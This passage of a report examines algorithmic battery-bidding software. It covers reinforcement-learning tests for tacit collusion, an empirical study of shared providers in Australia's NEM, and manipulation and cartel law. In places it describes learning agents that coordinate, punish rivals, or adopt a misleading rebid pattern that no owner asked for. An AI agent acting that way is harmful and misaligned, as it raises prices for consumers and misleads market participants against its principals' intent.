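A badly chosen bid format can make it harder for a bidding agent to learn. Market rules usually require the prices in a bid to rise from one step to the next, but a neural network may output them in any order, so developers often sort them. With ten steps, more than 3.6 million orderings of the outputs then produce the same bid, and the profit can't be traced to particular outputs. Clipping prices at a cap causes a related problem, because changes above the cap have no effect on the bid.

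Xu and colleagues compared such formats in a market where they could calculate the maximum profit. Agents that used sorting, clipping or a similar correction ended up 31 to 33 per cent below that maximum. Their profits rose early in training and then levelled off, so they could easily have seemed to have finished learning. In Xu and colleagues' own format, the network chooses positive price increments, which are added up so that the steps are always in order. The agent using this format ended up 3.3 per cent below the maximum.

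An agent that earns 31 per cent less than it could has a deviation gain of about 45 per cent, which could look like restraint in a test for collusion. The bidding format should also follow the real market's rules. In a simulation of the NEM, for example, agents should be able to change volumes but not band prices when they rebid.

Bidding agents can settle on poor bids because their rivals are also learning. Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024), in *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*, trained three independent Q-learning agents in a simple auction. The agents learned to predict their own profits accurately, which usually suggests that training has finished, but they could still have earned more by bidding differently.

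In a more complex auction with two agents, independent learners earned higher profits than agents with centralised critics. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues warn that a market designer would mistake these profits for a sign of strategic behaviour. In a price-only auction, the agents with centralised critics came much closer to equilibrium. Centralised training therefore makes poor learning a less likely explanation for high prices, but it also makes the agents less like real competitors.

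A tester can catch many learning failures by first training each agent alone against fixed rivals and comparing its profit with a calculated optimum. Harder, Mitridati and colleagues use optimisation to obtain an upper bound for this comparison in *How Satisfactory Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods Simulate Electricity Market Dynamics?*

Tests of bidding agents can use too few training runs. Two runs with identical settings can end differently because a random seed determines the agents' starting point and exploration. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou report no repeat runs, and Pan and colleagues used three seeds for most of their experiments. If three independent runs show no collusion, the true rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. It takes 59 runs without collusion to bring that upper bound below 5 per cent. Running that many is becoming more practical,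 since Pan and colleagues' software runs up to 33 times faster than older tools that do not use graphics processors.

Some simulations use unrealistic rivals. In Kell and colleagues' study, rivals always bid at cost, while Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's agents all used the same algorithm and trained together. A real bidder will meet a mixture of fixed rules, optimisers, learning software and human traders, and that mixture affects profits as well as coordination. In Pan and colleagues' simulation of 1,200 Belgian households, one household gained about €1.13 a day by charging its battery at midday and discharging it in the evening. Once around 210 to 240 households did the same, the gain became a loss. A thorough test therefore includes rivals of several types, not only learning agents.

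### What a pass or a failure establishes

If agents punish a deviator and all the other evidence points to coordination, the software has failed the test. This shows that the software can learn to coordinate in at least one simulated market, which is a good reason to withhold approval until somebody has found the cause, for example by changing the training partners or the information that the agents receive. It doesn't show whether the software would coordinate with real rivals, or how often.

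A pass applies only to the markets, rivals and random seeds tested, and it doesn't mean the bids are competitive. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's medium-demand agents showed no sign of collusion in any of the three tests, but their prices were above the competitive level because of the network. Whoever approves the software should therefore see the markup, deviation gain and exploitability for every setting, and decide separately whether the remaining market power is acceptable.

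## Looking for coordination in real bidding data

Simulations can show what bidding software is able to learn, but not how it behaves among real rivals. The NEM publishes every bid, so researchers can look for coordination in real bids too. The most direct attempt so far is Eschenbaum's study of Australian batteries, which concludes that batteries sometimes pass up profitable sales that would hurt other owners using the same software provider. This finding is less certain than the study's headline estimate suggests, and it concerns shared software rather than separate programs that learn to collude.

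### Why similar bids prove little

Batteries in the same region face the same weather, demand forecasts and prices. Most charge around midday, when solar power makes electricity cheap, and discharge in the evening. Two owners will therefore often submit similar bids even if they have never been in contact.

Shared software makes bids even more alike. Suppose one provider forecasts a price of $400 at 7 p.m. and another forecasts $250. The first provider's clients will all value their stored energy more and bid higher, so their bids will move together without any coordination, even if the software maximises each client's profit separately.

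This can still be bad for consumers. When one provider serves most of the batteries, their bids rise and fall together and the price swings more. In Eschenbaum's theoretical model, the average price stays the same, but consumers pay more in total because the price is highest when they use the most electricity.

Similar bids can also hurt battery owners, because batteries that all discharge at once lower the price they receive, as Declan Kelly points out in WattClarity's *Hot chips, algorithms and electricity markets*. Kelly worries that a provider might notice this and coordinate its clients' battery bids to push the price up.

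Correlated bids are consistent with all of these possibilities. It is a better sign of coordination when a battery forgoes profit that would have cost particular rivals money.

### Which batteries share a provider

AEMO doesn't record which software bids for which battery, so Eschenbaum matched them by hand using company filings, product pages and owners' public statements. The study covers 52 batteries from April 2025 to February 2026 and links 42 of them to 11 providers. Tesla's Autobidder serves 14 batteries totalling 2.32 GW, and Fluence's Mosaic serves 10 totalling 2.19 GW. Together they account for about two-thirds of the capacity with a known provider.

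Their shares are less even within regions, which matter more for prices. In New South Wales, Fluence has 63 per cent of the capacity whose provider is known, while Tesla has 59 per cent in Queensland and 57 per cent in Victoria. In South Australia, the largest share is only 29 per cent and belongs to the energy company AGL, which bids in-house.

Some of the links are educated guesses. Eschenbaum rates seven of the 14 Tesla links as "probable", which typically means the owner bought Tesla batteries, and these usually come with Tesla's software. Only one Fluence link has that rating. The study also can't detect when an owner switched providers. Random mistakes in the links would tend to hide an effect of shared software. But mistakes from inferring the software from the hardware could create a false effect, because owners of the same equipment may have similar warranties and wear costs and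 therefore bid alike.

### When battery charge levels became public

On 1 July 2025, AEMO began publishing the total energy stored in each region's batteries and each battery's level on the previous trading day. Until then, competitors had to infer this from prices and dispatch. Eschenbaum compared how closely pairs of batteries moved together within each day before and after the change. A correlation of 1 means that two batteries move in perfect step, and 0 means that their movements have no linear relationship.

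| Pair of batteries | Price level of discharge bids, before | After | Timing of rebids, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

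The timing of a battery's rebids comes close to identifying its software provider. Batteries with the same provider often rebid together, and did so more after July 2025. Rebid times are nearly unrelated between batteries with different providers, even in the same region.

The results for price levels are easier to misread. Eschenbaum reports that bids from the same provider moved together more strongly after the reform. For discharge bids, this is true only in relative terms, because the correlation between same-provider batteries in the same region hardly changed (0.369 to 0.371) while the other correlations fell.

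The reform also seems to have helped owners bid more profitably. Before it, a different energy bid would have earned the owner at least a dollar more in 21.7 per cent of the sampled cases. Afterwards, the share was 8.8 per cent. Eschenbaum attributes this to better information about scarcity. Some of the improvement may come from better measurement, because the study had to reconstruct the batteries' charge levels for the earlier period. That period was also only three months long.

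### Estimating the value of stored energy and changing the bids

An analyst must know what a battery's stored energy was worth to tell whether the battery passed up a profit. Eschenbaum estimated this value every week from the previous 90 days of market data, using a recursion like the one given earlier for a battery's marginal cost. In the evening, the median estimate was $151 per MWh when both the battery and the region's other batteries were low on charge, and $38 when both had plenty.

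Eschenbaum then changed real bids for intervals between 4 p.m. and 10 p.m., taking capacity that a battery had offered just above the clearing price and moving 10, 25 or 50 per cent of it down to that price. An open-source copy of AEMO's dispatch calculation cleared the whole market again, with every other bid unchanged, to show how much each battery in the region would have gained or lost.

The copy is accurate in ordinary conditions. Given the original bids, it reproduced AEMO's published prices with a median error of 5 cents per MWh, and 97 per cent of its prices were within $20 of the published ones.

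The method works only where different owners in the same region share a provider and have capacity near the clearing price. That left 12 Tesla batteries and seven Fluence batteries, with 49,481 altered bids between them.

### The conduct parameter

Let *G* be the profit that an altered bid would have brought the battery's owner, and let *R* be the resulting change in profit for other owners who use the same provider. *R* is usually negative, because extra supply lowers the price. If the bidder gives those rivals' profit a weight of λ, the original bid makes sense only if

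G + λR ≤ 0

The weight λ, called the conduct parameter, is 0 if the bidder's objective counts only the owner's profit and 1 if it gives equal weight to the rivals' profit.

Suppose a battery is selling 40 MW at $150 per MWh, and its stored energy is worth $110 per MWh. Offering another 20 MW would lower the price to $147. Over an hour, the owner would earn 20 × (147 − 110) = $740 on the extra sales and lose 40 × 3 = $120 on the existing ones, so *G* is $620. Other owners with the same provider are selling 300 MW, so *R* is −300 × 3 = −$900. A bidder maximizing only its own profit would have offered the extra 20 MW. Withholding it makes sense only if λ is at least 620/900, or about 0.69.

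Real data contain many missed profits, and no single λ explains them all. Leaving aside sampling weights, Eschenbaum chose the λ between 0 and 1 that minimises

Q(λ) = average of [max(G + λR, 0)]²

Suppose the data also include a second missed profit of $200 at a time when the same-provider rivals were selling nothing, so that *R* is 0. With λ at 0, Q is (620² + 200²)/2 = 212,200. With λ at 1, the first case is fully explained and Q falls to 200²/2 = 20,000. The improvement in fit is about 91 per cent.

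This improvement matters as much as λ itself, because if rivals' losses explain almost nothing, Q is nearly flat and the best λ can be 1 by chance.

### A pattern above 30 per cent

Eschenbaum grouped the results by the provider's share of near-margin battery capacity, meaning battery capacity offered within one price band of the clearing price. Gas and hydro plants don't count towards this share.

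| Provider's share | Tesla: λ | Tesla: improvement in fit | Fluence: λ | Fluence: improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |

Between 30 and 70 per cent, which corresponds to roughly 20 to 60 per cent of installed battery capacity, λ is close to 1 almost everywhere and the confidence intervals exclude 0. Below 30 per cent, λ is also 1, but this is uninformative because the improvement in fit is negligible. Above 70 per cent, too few intervals involve several owners for a reliable estimate.

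Eschenbaum describes 30 per cent as a genuine threshold for this conduct. The sharp rise in fit supports that reading, but the same conduct could also exist below 30 per cent without showing in the bids. In the example, suppose the same-provider rivals sell only 100 MW. Offering the extra capacity would then cost them $300, less than the $620 it earns the owner. Even a bidder with λ at 1 would offer it and look perfectly competitive. A supervisor should therefore not treat 30 per cent as a safe limit.

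The study also found no sign of coordination in frequency services, but it had almost no chance of detecting any, because the 2,804 altered frequency bids had a total effect of less than $5 on rivals with the same provider. The total for energy bids was $559,000.

Even where the effect is strongest, an improvement of 27.8 per cent leaves 72.2 per cent of Q in place, so most of the missed profit remains unexplained. Either the batteries often passed up estimated profits for reasons unrelated to same-provider rivals, or the estimates of those profits are wrong.

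### Placebo tests and other explanations

Extra supply lowers the price for every seller, so counting the losses of almost any group of rivals will explain some missed profits. Eschenbaum therefore repeated the calculation with 500 placebo groups of batteries that had other owners and providers. Each group had a similar number of batteries and installed capacity to the real one, and its batteries were also near the margin.

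No placebo group explained the missed profits as well as the real one. For Fluence, the real group improved the fit by 9.7 per cent and the placebo groups by 2.1 per cent on average. For Tesla, the figures were 19.6 and 13.2 per cent. This is the best evidence that the provider matters, but for Tesla, grouping unrelated batteries produced about two-thirds as much improvement on average as grouping its actual clients.

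Matching batteries by size has a weakness, because two batteries of the same size may be selling very different amounts at a given moment. A lower price reduces a battery's revenue only on what it is selling at that moment. Batteries with the same software also tend to bid alike, so they may sell at the same times without coordinating. A stricter placebo would match batteries on their actual sales.

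In another test, Eschenbaum randomly reassigned the rivals' losses among the altered bids 300 times. The real data fitted much better than the shuffled data, which is evidence of an effect. But most of the shuffles for Tesla also produced a λ of 1, so the λ of 1 is weak evidence of how strong the effect is.

An owner's private costs could also explain the restraint. Eschenbaum calculated how large an unobserved cost per MWh would have to be to explain the data as well as coordination does. For Fluence, it would have to be between $8 and $28, depending on the provider's share. For Tesla, it would have to be $16 in one range and $59 in another, and no such cost would be enough in the other two.

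Eschenbaum considers such costs implausibly large, because changing the numerical settings moved the estimated value of stored energy by at most $11. But that test measures only the precision of the calculation. An owner's real wear costs, or its forecast for later that evening, could easily differ from the estimate by $15 or more. The high Tesla figures are harder to dismiss this way.

The calculation also uses prices that the bidder could not have known for certain. Eschenbaum found the pattern mainly in rebids made within the last 15 minutes before dispatch, and not at all in those made more than an hour ahead. If hindsight were creating the pattern, it should be strongest in bids submitted long before dispatch. This largely rules out surprise about the current price as the explanation, but bidders may still have expected prices later in the evening to differ from those used in the calculation.

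As a final check, Eschenbaum estimated the weight that bidders put on other batteries belonging to the same owner, which should be 1. It was 1 for Tesla's clients, with a 12.4 per cent improvement in fit. The check was uninformative for Fluence's clients because they rarely own two batteries in the same region.

Together, these tests make it more likely than not that sharing a provider affects how much these batteries hold back. They don't establish that the software maximises the clients' joint profit.

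### What the conduct costs

Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at AU$5.5 million a year, of which Tesla accounts for AU$3.1 million and Fluence for AU$2.4 million. In the affected intervals, the most profitable altered bid would have lowered the price by a median of AU$1.28 per MWh and an average of AU$2.70. The average reduction is about 2 per cent of the AU$135 mean price in the sampled evening intervals.

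The AU$5.5 million cost is tiny compared with the whole market. The NEM trades roughly 180 terawatt-hours a year, so even at an average price of only AU$50 per MWh, turnover would be AU$9 billion and the cost about 0.06 per cent of it. The cost is also small compared with what batteries earn. In WattClarity, Kelly puts the average revenue of large batteries in 2024 at AU$150,000 per MW, which would come to about AU$1 billion for the 6.64 GW with a known provider.

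Eschenbaum calls the estimate conservative, because it changes one battery's bid at a time and holds all the others fixed. If several batteries stopped withholding at once, the price would probably fall further. The study also leaves out six days of extreme prices, when withholding can cost consumers most. But for each interval, the calculation keeps only the largest price reduction and drops negative ones, so random errors push the total up.

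The clients gain very little. In sampled cases where giving full weight to rivals using the same provider would have reversed the decision, owners gave up about AU$34,000 a year and those rivals kept about AU$65,000. Together they gained about AU$31,000, or perhaps AU$90,000 if the same pattern held in all eligible intervals. Most of the AU$5.5 million goes to other generators, which receive the same higher price. Few companies would risk prosecution for so little, so an unintended effect of the software is more plausible than a deliberate scheme.

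The cost could grow, since batteries make up 46 per cent of the 64 GW of projects waiting to connect to the NEM.

### What providers and battery owners say

The AER asked in early 2026 whether one provider's software might treat its clients' combined capacity as a single block. The companies replied in March and April, before Eschenbaum's paper appeared, so they could not respond to its evidence.

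Fluence (2026) rejects the idea most firmly. It says Mosaic keeps each client's batteries separate, so the software bidding for one unit "is unaware that Unit B even exists". It also says that no two customers use the product in the same way, and that traders can set their own price limits or enter bids by hand. Fluence attributes similar charging and discharging to batteries responding to the same prices. It says Mosaic uses machine learning to forecast prices and an optimiser to plan bids, and that reinforcement learning would be impractical because it can't reliably stay within limits such as those in a battery's warranty.

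Tesla (2026) says its software can't coordinate with other systems "without explicit human input", and that owners set price thresholds, charge limits and priorities. It has offered to show regulators how Autobidder works internally. Neither company's submission includes bidding data to support its account.

If Fluence's description is accurate, Mosaic can't be directly maximising its clients' joint profit. But separate calculations can still share assumptions. Fluence lists a "price elasticity assumption" among the settings for each battery, presumably describing how much the battery's own sales move the price. Suppose one battery lowers the price by $2 when it discharges, but five batteries with the same software tend to discharge together and lower it by $10. A model fitted to one battery's history could attribute the whole $10 to that battery. The software would then hold back too much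 of the battery's output, even though it had no data on the other batteries and no instruction to help them.

There is no public evidence that either provider makes this mistake. But it could produce something like the pattern Eschenbaum found even if no one intended to coordinate, and a provider could quickly check for the mistake.

Battery owners are less dismissive than the providers. Neoen owns several batteries that Eschenbaum links to Tesla's software. It told the AER that the market could suffer if a large enough share of batteries relied on the same software "without appropriate ringfencing", meaning separation between clients. It added that any limits should also account for the power large energy companies already have.

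In WattClarity, Kelly gives further reasons to doubt that bidding is coordinated. Owners have different contracts and goals, providers would be breaking the law for small gains, and an owner can profit by departing from a common strategy. The last point is a good argument against stable coordination in general, but it assumes that owners notice such opportunities, and Eschenbaum's evidence consists of opportunities of this kind that nobody took.

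Kelly also argues that autobidders strengthen competition by letting companies without a trading floor enter the market. That benefit is real and could easily outweigh a cost of AU$5.5 million, but it would be smaller if the new owners' software did not bid competitively.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Studies of other industries can help show whether the Australian result is a fluke. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price data but did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method detected adoption.

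Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions made at a brand's headquarters to predict whether its stations adopted the software.

Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In a 2020 version of the study, they put the average increase at 9 per cent. In areas with exactly two stations, they found no change in margins when only one station adopted and a 28 per cent increase when both did. The margin is only part of the price of petrol, so the price drivers paid rose by a much smaller percentage.

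The comparison is convincing because, if the software had only been better at predicting demand, a station without competitors should also have gained, and a single adopter in a pair should have gained something. The result therefore suggests that competition weakened. It doesn't show how, because the researchers did not know which software each station used. Two stations might have had the same provider, or two separate programs that learned to avoid price cuts.

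Germany requires petrol stations to report their prices publicly. Clark and Ershov (2023) note in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that such rules also give algorithms data to train on and a way to monitor competitors. The NEM's published bids can be used for the same purposes.

### Apartments in the United States

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) is the closest parallel to the Australian study. It uses data on rents, occupancy and software use in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Two products, YieldStar and LRO, dominated the market, and YieldStar's owner, RealPage, bought LRO in 2017.

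They found that during the recession of 2008–2010, buildings that used the software cut rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings that did not. During the recovery, these buildings charged more and had more vacancies. Software that responds faster to demand would produce both results, but coordination would not explain lower rents in a recession.

Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated how tenants choose between buildings, and tested whether rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by all users of the same product maximising their joint profit. Joint profit explained the rents better for both products before the merger. The data did not show coordination between users of different products, and the result for the merged company was statistically insignificant.

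The estimated effect was US$25 per apartment per month across 4.2 million apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim put the total at about US$1.5 billion a year, although US$25 a month for that many apartments works out to US$1.26 billion. Both totals are far larger than the Australian one, mainly because the rental market is much bigger.

| Study | Is the software known? | Main comparison | Size of effect |
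|---|---|---|---|
| Eschenbaum | Yes, for 42 batteries | Real bids and altered bids by the same battery | AU$2.70 per MWh on average in affected intervals |
| Assad and colleagues | No, only signs of adoption | Local markets where none, some or all stations adopted | Margins 28% higher in two-station markets when both adopted |
| Calder-Wang and Kim | Yes | Rents under separate and joint profit maximisation | US$25 per apartment per month |

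Economists disagree about the rental evidence. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, argue that landlords have little to gain from coordinating when their buildings are nearly full, because a rival with no empty apartments can't take their tenants. An article in PYMNTS suggests this may explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is fairly small. This resembles Case B, in which neither seller could replace the other and the price was high without coordination.

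Froeb and colleagues also find that sharing occupancy information can intensify competition. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), which is still preliminary, tries to separate the effect of pooled information from the effect of coordination. The distinction matters for batteries too, because sharing a forecast and sharing an objective can both raise bids when supply is tight, but they need different remedies.

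### Shared software and independent learners

Two of these studies identify the software, and both find that the behaviour of customers who share a provider is better explained by maximising joint profit than by each maximising its own. The studies cover different industries and use different methods, so together they make a reasonable case that shared software can weaken competition. Neither research team saw the code, so they can't say whether the cause is a joint objective, pooled data, a common assumption or something else.

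There is much less evidence on independent learners. The simulations described earlier show that separately trained programs can reach high prices. The German petrol study comes closest to field evidence, but the adopters it covered may have used the same software. No published study shows that separately developed bidders have learned to coordinate in the NEM. Eschenbaum's method was not designed to test for this, because λ measures only the weight a bidder puts on the profits of rivals with the same provider. If Fluence describes its optimiser accurately, trial-and-error learning is also unlikely to explain the pattern among its clients.

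A battery owner can investigate its own bids more reliably than an outside researcher can. The owner knows its wear costs, contracts and forecasts, so it can repeat Eschenbaum's calculation without guessing them. If the software regularly offers capacity just above the clearing price when selling it would have been profitable on the information available at the time, the owner should ask the provider why. It should also ask whether the price-impact setting was estimated for its battery alone.

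A regulator could also run the provider's software for one client twice on the same historical inputs, once with the other clients' data and settings present and once without. If the bids change, they depend on the other clients' data or settings. Even if the bids stay the same, a shared assumption could still be influencing them, so the regulator would have to examine how the provider chose its forecasts and settings.

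## What the law forbids and requires

Evidence that shared software makes batteries hold back doesn't establish whether anyone has broken the law. Rules against market manipulation can apply to a single owner acting alone, while competition law on agreements requires at least two companies. In the European Union, anyone who trades by algorithm has further duties, even if the software has never caused harm.

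### A misleading bid that nobody planned

Suppose a battery owner in the NEM uses software that learned its bidding policy in a simulator. All afternoon, it offers 100 MW at $90 for 7 p.m. The forecast price stays low, so the owner of a gas plant that takes two hours to start decides not to run it. At 6:50 p.m. the software moves the 100 MW into a $5,000 band, and the price jumps. It does this on most evenings when supply is tight, because the pattern scored well in training. The battery's owner never asked for this and hasn't noticed it.

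In an EU market, the owner would probably breach Article 5 of REMIT, which bans market manipulation and attempts at it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) revised the definition of manipulation, which covers placing, changing or withdrawing an order in a way that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers securing a price at an artificial level. ACER (2024), the EU agency that coordinates national energy regulators, states in its guidance that this definition does not require intent, so "a mere erroneous trading activity can end up being manipulative". A regulator would not have to show that the gas plant's owner was misled, because a likely effect is enough.

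ACER's guidance doesn't bind courts, but the wording of the law supports it. The definition of an attempt refers to intention, and the rule on spreading false information applies to people who "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false. The rule on misleading orders contains neither condition.

Intent matters mainly when a scheme fails. ACER describes a trading firm whose algorithm posts ten sell orders and one buy order, cancels them within minutes, and then does the reverse. Nobody reacts and nothing trades, but the firm has still attempted manipulation because it designed the algorithm to mislead. ACER lists an algorithm's code and design instructions as possible evidence of intent. The code of a learned policy may contain no instruction to mislead, so investigators would probably look at the training objective, the test results and what staff wrote when they saw those results.

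An owner accused of securing an artificial price has a defence if it can show that its reasons were legitimate and that the order followed accepted market practice. This will be difficult if the owner can't explain why the software made the bid. The defence doesn't cover misleading signals.

The US rule is harder to break by accident. Adopted by FERC in 2006 in Order No. 670, it prohibits fraud and deceit in connection with the electricity sales FERC regulates. FERC said in the order that a violation requires intentional, knowing or reckless conduct. Recklessness means an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the danger of misleading others was known or too obvious to miss. The owner in the example would probably not be reckless at first, but might be after ignoring several weeks of alerts about the 7 p.m. pattern. Showing intent was less difficult for FERC's staff in the JPMorgan case,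 because the traders had tested their bids and studied the results.

FERC also requires sellers with permission to charge market prices to give grid operators accurate information. FERC doesn't have to prove intent under this rule, but a seller has a defence if it took due care to prevent errors. The rule fits software that misreports a battery's available capacity better than it fits the 7 p.m. bids, each of which was a real offer while it stood.

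Australia's rule lies between the other two. The National Electricity Rules ban false or misleading bids and rebids, and treat each bid as a representation that the seller won't change it unless the conditions behind it change. A bid is misleading if the seller doesn't genuinely intend to honour it or has no reasonable basis for that representation. A court can infer that a bid was misleading from a pattern of conduct.

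The "reasonable basis" test is easier to apply than the test of whether the owner genuinely intended to honour a bid, which is awkward when the owner never saw the bid. If the software reverses its bid on most evenings when supply is tight, whether or not conditions have changed, the owner has no reasonable basis for implying that the bid will stand. An earlier version of the rule required bids to be made in "good faith", and the AER lost a case under it against the Queensland generator Stanwell in 2011. The current test took effect in 2016.

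| Rule | Must the regulator prove a state of mind? | Likely view of the 7 p.m. bids |
|---|---|---|
| REMIT Article 5 | Only for an attempt | Manipulation |
| FERC's anti-manipulation rule | Yes, at least recklessness | No breach until the owner knows of the pattern or ignores obvious signs |
| Australia's ban on false or misleading bids | Not if the bid had no reasonable basis | Misleading |

Manipulation law is a weak remedy for ordinary market power. If the software had offered the 100 MW at $5,000 from the start, it would have misled nobody, and neither the US nor the Australian rule would be likely to apply. An EU regulator could still argue that the price was artificial, which ACER describes as a price that fair and competitive supply and demand would not have produced. ACER also treats keeping available capacity out of the market as possible manipulation. But the regulator would have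 to rule out scarcity and the value of keeping the energy for later as explanations.

Australia's parliament passed a separate law in 2019 against bidding in bad faith or to manipulate spot prices. It was due to expire on 1 January 2026, and an owner's lawyers can confirm whether any of it still applies.

### Fines and recent cases

Under the revised REMIT, national law must allow a maximum fine for manipulation of at least 15 per cent of a company's annual turnover, and no fine may exceed 20 per cent. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is between €15 million and €20 million. If the company profited, the fine must at least equal the benefit. That minimum deters very little by itself. In the earlier example of a breach that gains €50,000 and has a 2 per cent chance of detection, it would cost the company €1,000 on average.

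FERC can fine a company more than US$1.5 million per violation for each day it continues.

Penalties in Europe have been small. According to ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), published fines for all REMIT breaches totalled just over €1.2 million in the year to March 2026. Most of that was a single €1 million fine against Enet Energy in Spain, which the regulator cut by 40 per cent for early payment. National authorities may impose more fines, since 453 possible breaches were under review at the end of June (ACER, 2026).

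The clearest case involving software also comes from Spain, where the regulator, CNMC, sanctioned Neuro Energia y Gestion, Gesternova and Axpo Iberia in 2024 for flooding an electricity exchange with orders from bots. Most of the orders were allegedly not genuine and lacked information the exchange needed to accept them. The regulator concluded that the companies wanted to slow the exchange's computers so that their genuine sell orders would be first in the queue when new capacity on the French border became available. At the time, the exchange ranked orders by arrival time, and the first sellers in the queue could match the most profitable buy orders. New market rules introduced ranking by price in March 2023. The sanctions could still be appealed when ACER described them.

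In that case, the regulator alleged that people had used software to carry out a plan. The case doesn't show how a regulator would treat a strategy that the software found by itself.

In 2022, Australia's Federal Court ordered the owner of South Australia's Hornsdale battery to pay AU$900,000 because the battery could not provide all the frequency services the owner had offered. The duty to offer only what the equipment can deliver also applies to bids that software writes, so an autobidder needs accurate information about the plant as well as good price forecasts.

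### Why tacit collusion usually escapes cartel law

In Case A, two sellers kept the price at €50 because each expected the other to retaliate if undercut. If they never communicated, a cartel prosecutor would probably have no case. US law requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone isn't enough. EU law also bans "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. But it lets each company adapt to what it sees its rivals doing.

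Most competition laws still depend on contact or agreement between companies, partly because a remedy is hard to define without them. A court can order two managers to stop telephoning each other, but it can't sensibly order a seller to ignore its rivals' prices. This objection is weaker for software, because a regulator can copy a program, test how it responds when a rival undercuts its price, and require its developer to remove an input or retrain it. The law could therefore regulate a program's learned strategy of punishing rivals that undercut it more directly than it can regulate a manager's thoughts.

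Since 2017, Australia has banned concerted practices that have the purpose, effect or likely effect of substantially lessening competition. Regulators must show some form of cooperation, but they don't have to prove that anyone made a commitment. Responding independently to public bids is not cooperation, so two separately trained autobidders that learned to punish each other would probably fall outside the ban unless their owners had been in contact. The position is less clear if an owner discovers the strategy and keeps using it because rivals' software does the same.

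REMIT might cover some of this conduct. Its ban on artificial prices applies to "a person, or persons acting in collaboration", and ACER reads it as requiring neither intent nor a guilty state of mind. A regulator could argue that even one seller's learned punishments secured an artificial price. The regulator would still have to show what the price would have been under competition and which seller's orders were responsible. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's tests show that this is difficult even in a small simulated market.

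### How a shared provider can create an agreement

Competition lawyers call an arrangement "hub-and-spoke" when rivals coordinate through a common supplier or customer. The rivals don't have to speak to one another, but each must at least know about the common plan and go along with it.

The EU's Court of Justice considered collusion through shared software in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system. Its operator sent them a message announcing a 3 per cent cap on discounts, then built the cap into the system. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they had distanced themselves, for example by objecting publicly or regularly giving larger discounts. Receiving the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew of it.

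Providers of bidding software can be liable, as well as the companies that use it. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised cartel meetings, although it did not sell the products whose prices the cartel fixed.

US courts distinguish between using the same software and coordinating through it. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The hotels had licensed it separately and could ignore its recommendations, and the plaintiffs did not allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

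The case against RealPage, which makes the rent-setting software described earlier, concerned exactly such data. The US Justice Department and several states sued in 2024, alleging that landlords gave the company private information about rents and leases, which it used to recommend prices to their competitors. In November 2025, the department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would:

- stop the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent
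- allow private data in training only if it is at least 12 months old
- prevent models from estimating price effects for areas smaller than a state
- remove or redesign features that limit price cuts or align competitors' prices
- appoint a monitor to check compliance.

The settlement needed a court's approval, so anyone using it as a model should check the final judgment. In separate lawsuits brought by tenants, more than two dozen landlords and property managers agreed in 2025 to pay over US$140 million in total.

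For a provider of battery-bidding software, the closest equivalent to private lease data is a client's planned bids, current charge level or price settings. Under the RealPage terms, the provider could train a forecasting model on its clients' old records, but its software couldn't use one client's live data when bidding for a competitor.

Some US states have gone further. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices between owners. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers all industries. It bans using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an unlawful agreement, and bans coercing anyone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. An algorithm counts as common if at least two parties use it and it draws on competitors' data, confidential or not. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get past the first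 stage of a lawsuit. It could in principle apply to battery bidding, although federal regulation of wholesale electricity prices would complicate such a case.

Australia's competition regulator sued the petrol price service Informed Sources and several fuel retailers in 2014, alleging that sharing prices in near real time made coordination easier. The parties settled in 2015, and the service agreed to make its data available to consumers. This remedy would help less in the National Electricity Market (NEM), where bids are already public.

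The provider described earlier leaves one of its five clients' batteries idle so that the other four earn more. If the owners signed up on the understanding that it would maximise their combined revenue, they would have a serious cartel problem. If the provider did this secretly, the owners might have a defence, but the provider's own position would be worse. If it optimised each battery separately and shared only a price forecast, the arrangement would look much more like that of the Las Vegas hotels.

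Eschenbaum's results don't settle which of these descriptions fits Tesla or Fluence, because bidding data can't show whether owners knew about a common plan.

REMIT's ban on insider trading gives owners another reason to keep client data separate. Information about a client's pending orders can count as inside information once the client passes it to a company that trades on its behalf, if the information is precise and likely to move prices significantly. A provider that uses one client's pending orders to trade for another may therefore be insider trading, even if there is no cartel.

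### Duties under REMIT Article 5a

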